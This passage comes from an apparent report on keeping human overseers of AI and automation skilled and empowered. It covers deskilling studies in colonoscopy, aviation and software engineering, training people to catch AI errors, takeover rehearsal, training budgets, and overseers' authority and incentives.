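The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022) recommends that US airlines and training centres develop policies, procedures and training for controlling an aircraft's path. These cover hand-flying, managing automated systems, monitoring, and energy management, which means keeping a safe combination of height and speed. The circular does not bind airlines by itself, but separate FAA regulations require them to train pilots in these subjects. An airline that only encouraged its pilots to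 switch off the autopilot on quiet days would neglect most of them, because the pilots would mainly be practising hand-flying, the skill that had lasted best in Casner and colleagues' results.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. The AI marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths.

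*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

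*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such fall at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study followed the hospital's doctors for three years and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at unaided examinations. The other doctors showed no significant change.

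Doctors in both countries alternated between aided and unaided work. After AI arrived in Poland, doctors there did 47% of their examinations without it, close to the proportion in Japan. So alternation alone can't explain why detection fell in one country and held steady in the other.

The detection rate in the Polish study may have fallen because the patients changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any decline in the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but couldn't adjust for every difference between the two groups.

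They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. She adds that the Polish team didn't make clear whether patients were randomly assigned to an unaided examination.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found before the AI arrived, though the difference could be chance. If the AI was helping, the rate would probably have risen, unless the patients had changed or the doctors were looking less carefully on all days. A clinic that compared only its AI days with its non-AI days would have seen a gain of 2.9 percentage points and missed the overall fall in detection.

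Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If they are right, the problem is mainly one of attention, and more hours of unaided practice might not solve it, since the Polish doctors were already working unaided almost half the time.

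The Japanese study has weaknesses too. Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also attributes the decline in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors, although that study included only experienced ones.

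Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different objection, that AI might distract doctors with tiny growths that matter less. In the Japanese hospital, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The Japanese researchers answered in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that AI was unlikely to affect the detection of cancers averaging two centimetres across. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in unmeasured ways.

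Some figures in the reply don't add up. The researchers report 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. In groups of 2,356 patients, that would be 1.3% and 0.7%, but they give the rate without AI as 1.8%. If the counts are right, the difference in cancers is still unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03), but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests, and the difference in high-grade adenomas (79 against 72) could easily be chance. This dispute is about whether AI helps doctors find the growths that matter while it is on. It doesn't show that their unaided skill declined, but it does show that the adenoma detection rate can stay steady while what doctors find changes.

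In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. This design makes a lasting loss of skill easier to detect. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

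| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, because doctors with higher detection rates did more of the examinations in the last phase. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in that phase, so the result for them is uncertain.

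Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may have been temporary. When their unaided work got worse, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A temporary fall would fit a problem of attention better than a lost skill. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different outcomes, polyps by size in Norway and adenomas in Poland.

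The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish finding as an early signal that needs confirmation. This seems right, although the review's search missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies. Together, the three studies give little evidence that this kind of AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

This may not hold for other jobs. A doctor who uses this AI still steers the camera, looks at the bowel and decides what to remove, whereas an estimator whose AI reads the survey and calculates the price may do none of the original work. None of the three teams compared doctors who alternated between working with and without AI to doctors who used it all the time, so they did not test whether rotated practice preserves skill.

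### Choosing what to practise and how often

In a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. An organisation that follows this advice still has to decide what people should practise, how often, and who should pay for it.

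The practice should include the thinking that the automation normally does. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that works out which way to move the controls. Casner and colleagues think that hand-flying with the flight director on probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at scanning their instruments. Similarly, an estimator who types a quote from measurements the AI has already extracted doesn't practise extracting them, so she needs to start with the surveyor's drawings.

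The list of failures from the job assessment can guide what people practise. If the worst failure is a slow drift in hotel prices, the person responsible should practise judging what a room is worth as well as freezing prices. The cases should also vary so that people don't just memorise the answers to a few familiar problems.

Physical skills may still need practice. In a reply printed alongside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation weakens pilots' manual flying. This is less reassuring than Casner and colleagues' result. A pilot who learned to fly by hand thoroughly and does it occasionally may keep the skill, but there is no guarantee that it will last indefinitely.

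There is no established interval for how often office workers should practise without the AI. In aviation, the pilots in the 1971 experiment were significantly worse at the cognitive parts of flying after four months. Casner and colleagues report that US rules allow at most six months of inactivity before flying on instruments, but almost two years before flying by sight without passengers. The gap reflects how much faster people forget procedures and judgement than how to handle the controls.

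If a skill becomes unreliable after four months, people who practise every four months are at their worst just before each session, and the AI could fail then. For work that depends on judgement, an employer with no data of its own might start with practice at least every two months, then lengthen the interval if people's unaided results don't decline. Spreading the practice out also helps. An estimator who does all 24 of the year's unaided quotes in January then goes eleven months without practice, while one who does two each month never goes more than a few weeks.

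Manual practice can use live work or simulation. Live work has real customers, ordinary distractions and results that count, but it rarely contains the failure the organisation most fears, and creating that failure in a working aircraft or clinic would be reckless. Simulation suits rare and dangerous failures, and it needn't be elaborate. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators may help pilots maintain cognitive skills. The window company could have staff practise on old surveys whose correct prices it already knows.

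**Feedback.** People who practise without learning the result may repeat their mistakes. With old surveys, they can check their answer straight away, whereas a mistake in a live quote may take weeks to show. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can confirm whether a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, but the doctor doesn't find out about the ones they missed. A doctor's detection rate gives some indication of how many they miss, but only over many patients. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unaided examinations each after the AI arrived, and with so few, chance typically moves a doctor's rate by about seven percentage points. An individual doctor couldn't have told a six-point decline from chance.

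If people do worse work without the AI, manual practice puts those they serve at risk. Zhou reports a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. At those rates, switching the AI off would mean finding adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients. Patients seen during practice would bear that risk so that the doctor could help future patients if the AI failed.

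How much patients actually lose when doctors practise without AI depends on the doctor. At Zhou's hospital, a trial found no significant difference in adenoma detection with and without AI. In Norway, experienced doctors did no better with AI, so their patients would have lost nothing measurable on days without it. Inexperienced doctors did much better with it, so their patients would have had worse examinations on those days. A hospital could begin by turning the AI off for experienced doctors and having inexperienced ones practise under a colleague's supervision or on recorded examinations.

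Staff shouldn't bear the cost either. If the window company pays estimators by the number of quotes they finish, an unaided quote that takes an hour reduces their pay. They will avoid practice or rush it unless the company counts it as ordinary work.

### Working cases blind alongside the AI

Often the person can practise on a real case without the customer depending on their answer alone. The AI works on the case as usual, and the person works on it without seeing the AI's output. The person then compares the two answers before anything takes effect.

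Suppose the quoting AI gets 1% of quotes wrong and an out-of-practice estimator gets 4% wrong. As before, a remade window costs £800, an unaided quote takes an hour and an estimator costs £20 an hour.

If the estimator's unaided quote goes straight to the customer, the company pays £20 in wages and accepts an extra 3% risk of an £800 mistake, which costs £24 on average. One practice quote therefore costs £44 more than using the AI unchecked. If the estimator works blind alongside the AI, the company still pays £20, but comparing the two quotes can also catch the AI's mistakes. If the comparison catches them all, it saves £8 on average, so the practice quote costs £12. For four estimators who each do two practice quotes a month, the yearly cost then falls from £4,224 to £1,152.

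These figures assume that the estimator and the AI never make the same mistake, and that somebody resolves each disagreement correctly and quickly. If the surveyor wrote down the wrong width, the two quotes will agree but both will be wrong. Even so, the method gives the estimator almost immediate feedback, and the company can see how good her unaided work is if it records her answer before the comparison.

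The weakness is that people may relax when they know the AI will catch their mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which people became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. An estimator who expects a second answer may also put less effort into her own. The company can reduce the temptation by giving her results based on her first recorded answer, and by sometimes using old surveys without an AI quote as backup.

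Blind work suits tasks that produce an answer that can wait a while before anyone uses it, such as a quote, a diagnosis or a forecast. Two parties can't independently steer the same aircraft, but pilots can work blind on some parts of a flight. Casner and colleagues explain that when the flight management computer calculates where to start the descent, the crew should back it up with their own rough calculation. A pilot who does this before looking at the computer's answer gets a little practice on every flight, without an extra session.

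Colonoscopy may allow something similar. A doctor could examine one section of the bowel with the AI's marks hidden, then reveal them and look again before moving on. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and the doctor would learn what they had missed. This would lengthen the examination, and none of the three colonoscopy studies tested it.

### Skills that people can let lapse

Practice takes time, and not every old skill is worth practising. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a fall in unaided performance need not be a problem. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest, a shift they call skill reallocation. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps, for example, might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe only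 if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading.

The Polish results don't show whether the doctors gained anything in return. Finding fewer adenomas without AI may be acceptable if AI is nearly always available and patients do better overall. But freeing up attention is only a benefit if people use it for something useful. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, pilots with more automation spent more time thinking about things unrelated to the flight.

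Surgeons have faced a similar choice without AI. They used to remove gallbladders through a long incision, and now usually operate through several small ones with a camera. As a result, younger surgeons get much less practice at open operations. It would be hard to justify giving a patient a larger wound and a slower recovery just to keep the surgeon in practice, so surgeons have reasonably accepted losing some of that experience.

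However, they can't abandon open surgery altogether. If heavy bleeding or scar tissue makes the camera operation unsafe, the surgeon may have to switch to an open one. The remaining open operations therefore include many of the hardest. Bainbridge described much the same problem in automated plants.

A hospital could respond by having fewer surgeons do the open operations. Suppose it has ten surgeons and 40 open operations a year. If all ten share the operations equally, each does four. If two specialists do them all, each does 20 and stays in much better practice, but one of them must always be close enough to reach the operating theatre in time. The other eight can let their open technique lapse, but in their everyday work they still have to recognise when an operation is going wrong and call for help early.

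The same reasoning applies to the window company. If the quoting AI goes down, customers are willing to wait two days, so two or three people who can estimate without it may be enough to handle the urgent quotes. The rest of the staff could safely forget the slower parts of the calculation, but everyone who approves quotes still needs to be able to read a survey.

Before letting a skill lapse, the company should also consider how hard it would be to regain. If two estimators still have it, they can teach a third in a few months. Once both have retired, the company may have nobody who can teach it or judge whether a new recruit is any good at it.

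## Training people to catch and correct the AI's errors

Manual practice preserves a skill only in people who already have it. At the window company, a new estimator who has always worked with the quoting AI has no such skill to preserve. An experienced estimator may read surveys well but not know which mistakes the AI tends to make, and perhaps neither has ever done a full day's quotes without the AI.

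People who oversee an AI need to learn the underlying work, learn how that particular AI fails, and practice taking over from it. Most of the recent experiments are about learning the work.

### Learning the work with an AI at hand

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether software engineers learn a new skill when an AI helps them with the task. The 52 engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

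Anthropic, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is what someone overseeing AI-written code has to do. The true gap may be slightly smaller than 17 points, because the paper gives a difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows roughly 65% for the group without AI. Either way, the difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

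The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical engineer with AI ran into one. Many of those errors involved the same Trio concepts as the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers learned to debug by solving these errors unaided. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI access.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

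| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
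| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny. The engineers also chose how to use the AI, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as engineers with no AI. That suggests a careful user can avoid the loss, but the only hint that AI can teach more than working alone comes from two people's scores. Engineers who retyped the AI's code did no better than those who pasted it, so a rule against pasting would probably achieve little.

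Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI users scored lower at every level of experience, so experienced staff who move to an unfamiliar system may need time set aside for learning as much as beginners do. But the engineers took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the trial can't show what they would have known after months on the job.

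*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised maths problems with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 or a guided version that gave hints instead of answers. All the students then sat an exam without help. For the two AI groups, the table shows the average scores of the students who had no AI plus the researchers' estimated effects.

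| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and prevented the drop in exam scores, but it did not measurably improve them.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time in the researchers' tests. It nevertheless attributes the harm mainly to students using the chatbot as a crutch. The guided tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so it differed from the chatbot in accuracy as well as in withholding answers, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

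Students who had used the chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and students who had used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. An employer who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work, or asks them how much they have learned, could be badly misled. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results with AI on logic puzzles also overstated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for help then solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, although weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

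### Why some people keep what they gain

Customer-support agents seem to have fared better than the students. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts the school experiment with a study of 5,172 agents whose software suggested replies during live chats. With the suggestions, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

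The software occasionally broke down, so the researchers could see how the agents worked without it. During these outages, agents still finished chats faster than before they had the AI. The gain was small for agents who had used it for only a month and larger for those who had used it for three, as one would expect if they were gradually learning. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely improved, but those who had often ignored them did not.

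Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The chats during outages may also have been unusual. Agents appeared to save at least as much time without the AI as with it, which is a reason for caution. The researchers knew only how long the outage chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the customers' problems.

Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain the different results. A support agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and soon gets to try again, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. He presents this as a hypothesis, since neither study tested it.

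The studies also measured different abilities. An agent can learn a good opening question by using it fifty times and still not recognise a bad suggestion. In the outage data, agents got quicker, while Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether engineers could find mistakes, so the quiz result is more relevant to training overseers.

But AI doesn't always reduce what people can do alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students who studied with AI did better on a later test without it, and some of the gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such trials, puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations. More students broke the test rules in the AI group, and excluding rule-breakers gives estimates from 0.15 to 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them.

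According to the overview, the gains came mainly from students who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. The overview also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help reduced later unaided performance, mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. Together with the engineers' results, these findings suggest that people learn when they do the thinking they need to practise rather than having the AI do it.

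People in these studies usually chose how to use the AI, so the pattern could partly reflect who they were. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that stronger signs of AI use in practice records went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The study's explanation is that competitions without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. Two trainees can therefore hand in equally good AI-assisted work but have learned very different amounts, so an employer needs to test them without AI to tell them apart.

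Bastani and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because the researchers, not the students, decided who got which tool. It is a good reason for the window company to set up a training version of the quoting AI that offers hints but hides its price until the trainee has worked one out.

Reviewing the AI's finished quotes is probably a poor way for a new estimator to start. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) argue in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning* that checking the AI's output is what keeps people learning, but that beginners often don't know enough to spot errors. They expect checking to matter most for people with intermediate skill, who can sense that an answer is off but may struggle to say why. These claims are untested, but they suggest teaching estimators to quote by hand before they review the AI's quotes.

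### Learning how this AI fails

The simplest way to prepare people for an AI's mistakes is to warn them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether a warning is enough. In the experiment, 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis.

The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. The researchers then warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During three 20-minute training sessions, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half the students. After each session, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults.

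In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned about failures, 80% overlooked the missed fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. An employer would much prefer that people learn this in training, before their mistakes can affect customers.

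The benefit didn't extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. These trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing wrong. People seem to learn which part of a system to distrust, so their training has to include each important kind of failure.

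Checking wasn't always enough, either. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. They misjudged the evidence because they didn't know the work well enough, and more examples of the aid failing might not fix that.

The experiment had only about ten students in each group and tested them on the day of their training, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it holds for professionals. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." The two experiments are compatible with this conclusion, because exposure to failures made people check more but didn't stop them from sometimes following wrong advice.

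There is little comparable evidence on current AI tools. A 20-hour course in AI literacy didn't fully protect physicians from ChatGPT's flawed suggestions, perhaps because a general course is more like a warning about failures than experience of them. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers in which AI improved results on 18 consulting tasks but made people less likely to solve another task, which researchers had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. He points out that such a task can look like the ones the AI does well. Neither study tested whether practice with the AI's typical failures would have helped.

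The window company could still try this training with little effort. It could take realistic mistakes from the corrections that staff recorded during the trial period, such as a misread width, an ignored page of the survey, or a price given without a caveat for a window that nobody measured. Ten quotes with two mistakes, as in Bahner and colleagues' training, would take two and a half hours at 15 minutes a quote. The trainer should then go through the results with the estimator, including what the estimator could have noticed.

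The set should also contain correct quotes that look odd, because a trainee who expects mistakes everywhere may start changing good quotes. Bahner and colleagues measured missed failures but not how often people wrongly overruled the aid. As the approval formula showed, needless changes can do more harm than missed errors when the AI is accurate. The company also needs new examples after a major update, because the AI's mistakes may have changed.

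### Rehearsing a takeover

Someone who knows the work and the AI's weaknesses can still take over badly. When the quoting system goes down, the estimators have to find the surveys, decide which customers can wait and agree who does what, and they will do this faster if they have done it before.

In nuclear power plants, such rehearsal is a condition of the job. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing rules (10 CFR Part 55), control-room operators must complete back-to-back refresher programmes, each lasting no more than two years, and take a practical test every year. They must also practise responding to certain emergencies every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. Plants use simulators for this.

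The rules also require operators to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active. An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty. Few offices need this much, but any office could list the events that everyone rehearses each year and set a minimum amount of ordinary work, with retraining for anyone who falls below it.

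*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what can happen without any rehearsal. A Finnish IT services company had used specialised software for over a decade to calculate how its fixed assets such as equipment lost value and to fill in the tax forms. The software followed rules and was not AI in today's sense. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the accountants.

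Several times, the accountants didn't know how to calculate or report the figures. They hadn't been able to tell the company what the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one did. The old system automatically allocated certain depreciation differences to the assets. The company considered this feature a luxury and left it out of the new system, and the accountants took months to notice that the balance sheet didn't match. By then, nobody had made the allocations for two years.

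The managers had not expected this problem. In Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila recalls the assumption that a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this" without the software. The team's later study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), concludes that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills are being lost while the automation is running.

The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old system's forms into spreadsheets and writing manuals together. The company sent them on courses and paid the old software's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. One accountant, who had done this work on the side, now spent most of her time on it.

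Only three of the interviewees had used both systems, and one of them had never done the work by hand, so she had no manual skill to lose. Some of the disruption would also have occurred with skilled staff, because the new system created more manual work.

The old software included explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely read them. They also got little from seminars on changes in tax law, because they knew the supplier would update the software. People have little reason to study what a machine reliably does for them, so an employer has to give them a reason. If each accountant had done the calculations for a few assets by hand once a year and compared the results with the software's, the company would have discovered the problem while it still had the software.

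### Budgeting for training and for successors

A training budget should start with hours per person. For one estimator at the window company, a year's training might look like this:

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Two unaided quotes a month | 24 |
| Four sets of ten quotes containing known mistakes | 10 |
| Two half-days working without the AI | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

That is 2.5% of a 1,680-hour working year. For four estimators at £20 an hour, it costs £3,360 in wages, about as much as remaking four windows. The hours are a first guess, and the company should change them once it has tested how well people do.

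The company also has to replace estimators who leave. The number of trainees it needs at any time is roughly:

people needed × share who leave each year × years of training ÷ share of trainees who qualify and stay

Suppose the company needs four estimators, a quarter of them leave each year, training takes 18 months, and three in four trainees qualify and stay. It then needs 4 × 0.25 × 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 trainees at all times. If training took three years, it would need four.

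Those trainees need to learn on simple, standard quotes that a beginner can manage, but a company will tend to automate these first because an AI is likely to be most reliable on them. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Rinta-Kahila predicts that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding if they lack hands-on experience, and says the same of accounting and law. No long-term study has yet confirmed this, but a company that waits for one may have stopped training people by then.

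A company can keep enough work for trainees without giving up much automation. Suppose a trainee has to complete 600 unaided quotes over 18 months before approving the AI's quotes alone. Two trainees would then do 800 a year. At 120 quotes a day and 250 working days, the company produces 30,000 a year, so it needs to reserve fewer than 3% for trainees. Trainees should begin with simple windows and move on to awkward ones. If they quote the same jobs as the AI without seeing its quotes, and an estimator compares the two, customers don't bear the risk of a beginner's mistakes.

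At an hour per quote, this takes 800 hours of trainees' time, plus 200 hours of estimators' time if each comparison takes 15 minutes. Even if trainees earn as much as estimators, the total cost is £20,000 a year, or about 67p for every quote the company sends out.

The company could avoid this cost by hiring experienced estimators from its competitors, but only while those competitors keep training new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, which suggests that companies shouldn't count on their competitors to keep training them.

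The damage from cutting junior posts appears slowly. If the window company stops training for two years, it will still have about two of its four estimators and may think it has saved money. But new trainees need 18 months, and another one or two estimators will probably leave in that time. The company could then have only one experienced estimator left, who would have to both check the AI's quotes and teach the trainees.

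## Authority, staffing and legal duties of the overseer

Suppose the window company's last experienced estimator sees from the survey that a quote uses the wrong width. It is ten to five, the sales manager has promised the customer a price today, and the last time the estimator held a quote back, she had to write a page explaining why. She approves the quote. More training wouldn't have helped, because she had already spotted the mistake.

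### What an overseer needs besides skill

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects in a way that matters. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or if the workplace ignores objections by default. The hotel clerk would have the same problem if her button froze prices on the hotel's own website but travel sites kept selling the room for £1.50.

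Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. An estimator who reads surveys well may still lack it if she can see the quote on her screen but the survey is in a system she can't log in to.

Someone with self-control can choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job. Exhaustion or dull work can take this away. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of driverless cars, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Uber's test operator in Tempe had much the same job, although she also chose to stream a television show.

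Finally, people with fitting intentions want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct an AI's unfair rankings. These duties conflict if correcting a ranking means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper.

Skill is not a separate condition in this account, because it works through the others. The account is an untested proposal, and requiring all four conditions seems too strict. For example, a clerk who cares only about her bonus will still stop the £1.50 sale if the bonus depends on revenue, which helps employers because they can change bonuses more easily than motives.

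### Who may stop the system

The hotel clerk has only three minutes to stop a £1.50 sale. That leaves no time to find a manager, so she must be able to stop it without permission.

She also needs to know how sure she should be before she freezes prices. Suppose a needless freeze costs the hotel £100 in lost bookings and a real pricing failure costs £5,000. A freeze is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%. A clerk who follows this rule may find that most of her freezes were unnecessary. If her manager criticises her for each one, she will learn to wait until she is nearly certain, and the resellers will have bought the rooms by then.

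Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, expects many employees to reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects them when they do. He wants managers to set rules on who may intervene and under what conditions, and to inform everyone an intervention could affect. At the hotel, reception staff need to know about a price freeze before a guest asks why the website won't take a booking.

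Paperwork can undo these rules. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify decisions may make people more attentive, but an overseer who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs through. The window company could ask overseers to give a one-line reason for each correction and for a similar number of randomly chosen approvals, so that approving is no longer the way to avoid writing.

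When a doubt needs a second opinion, the estimator should know whom to ask, who covers when that person is away, and what happens if nobody answers. Holding the quote until someone answers gives the sales manager a reason to make sure someone does, while sending it anyway leaves the estimator with very little power over it. Whoever answers these questions should not lose money or miss a target when a quote is late.

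### Pay, conflicting roles and shifts

Suppose the company pays estimators £5 for each quote they approve. At 15 minutes a quote, an estimator earns £20 an hour. If she spends only five minutes on each, she earns £60 an hour, and the company pays the £800 for any window that doesn't fit. Paying by the hour removes this incentive to rush, but a target of 12 approvals an hour would bring it back.

Paying a bonus for each correction is also risky because it would encourage needless changes. Sterz and colleagues mention research in which people overrode a system's outputs to feel needed. If the company wants to reward accuracy, it should count both missed errors and needless changes, weighted by the harm each causes.

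A salesperson on commission shouldn't approve their own quotes, because they gain from the sale today and someone else deals with the window six weeks later. Baum and Laux discuss the less obvious conflict of a person who both helps run a process and oversees it. This person knows the process well but may lack the distance to criticise it. When nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux suggest adding independent layers, with one person reviewing patterns across many decisions and another checking that the organisation follows its rules. They also suggest having the system show the operator where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In a small company, the owner could read twenty approved quotes a month.

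There is no general rule for how long an overseer's shift should last. Mackworth's half-hour limit applies to watching a display on which almost nothing happens, so a company that needs this kind of watching should rotate people about that often. People may be able to review varied documents for much longer. The number of decisions may matter as much as the hours. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. An employer can check for a similar decline by planting errors early and late in a shift, then set the limit before people begin to miss more of them.

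### Making oversight a reasonable job

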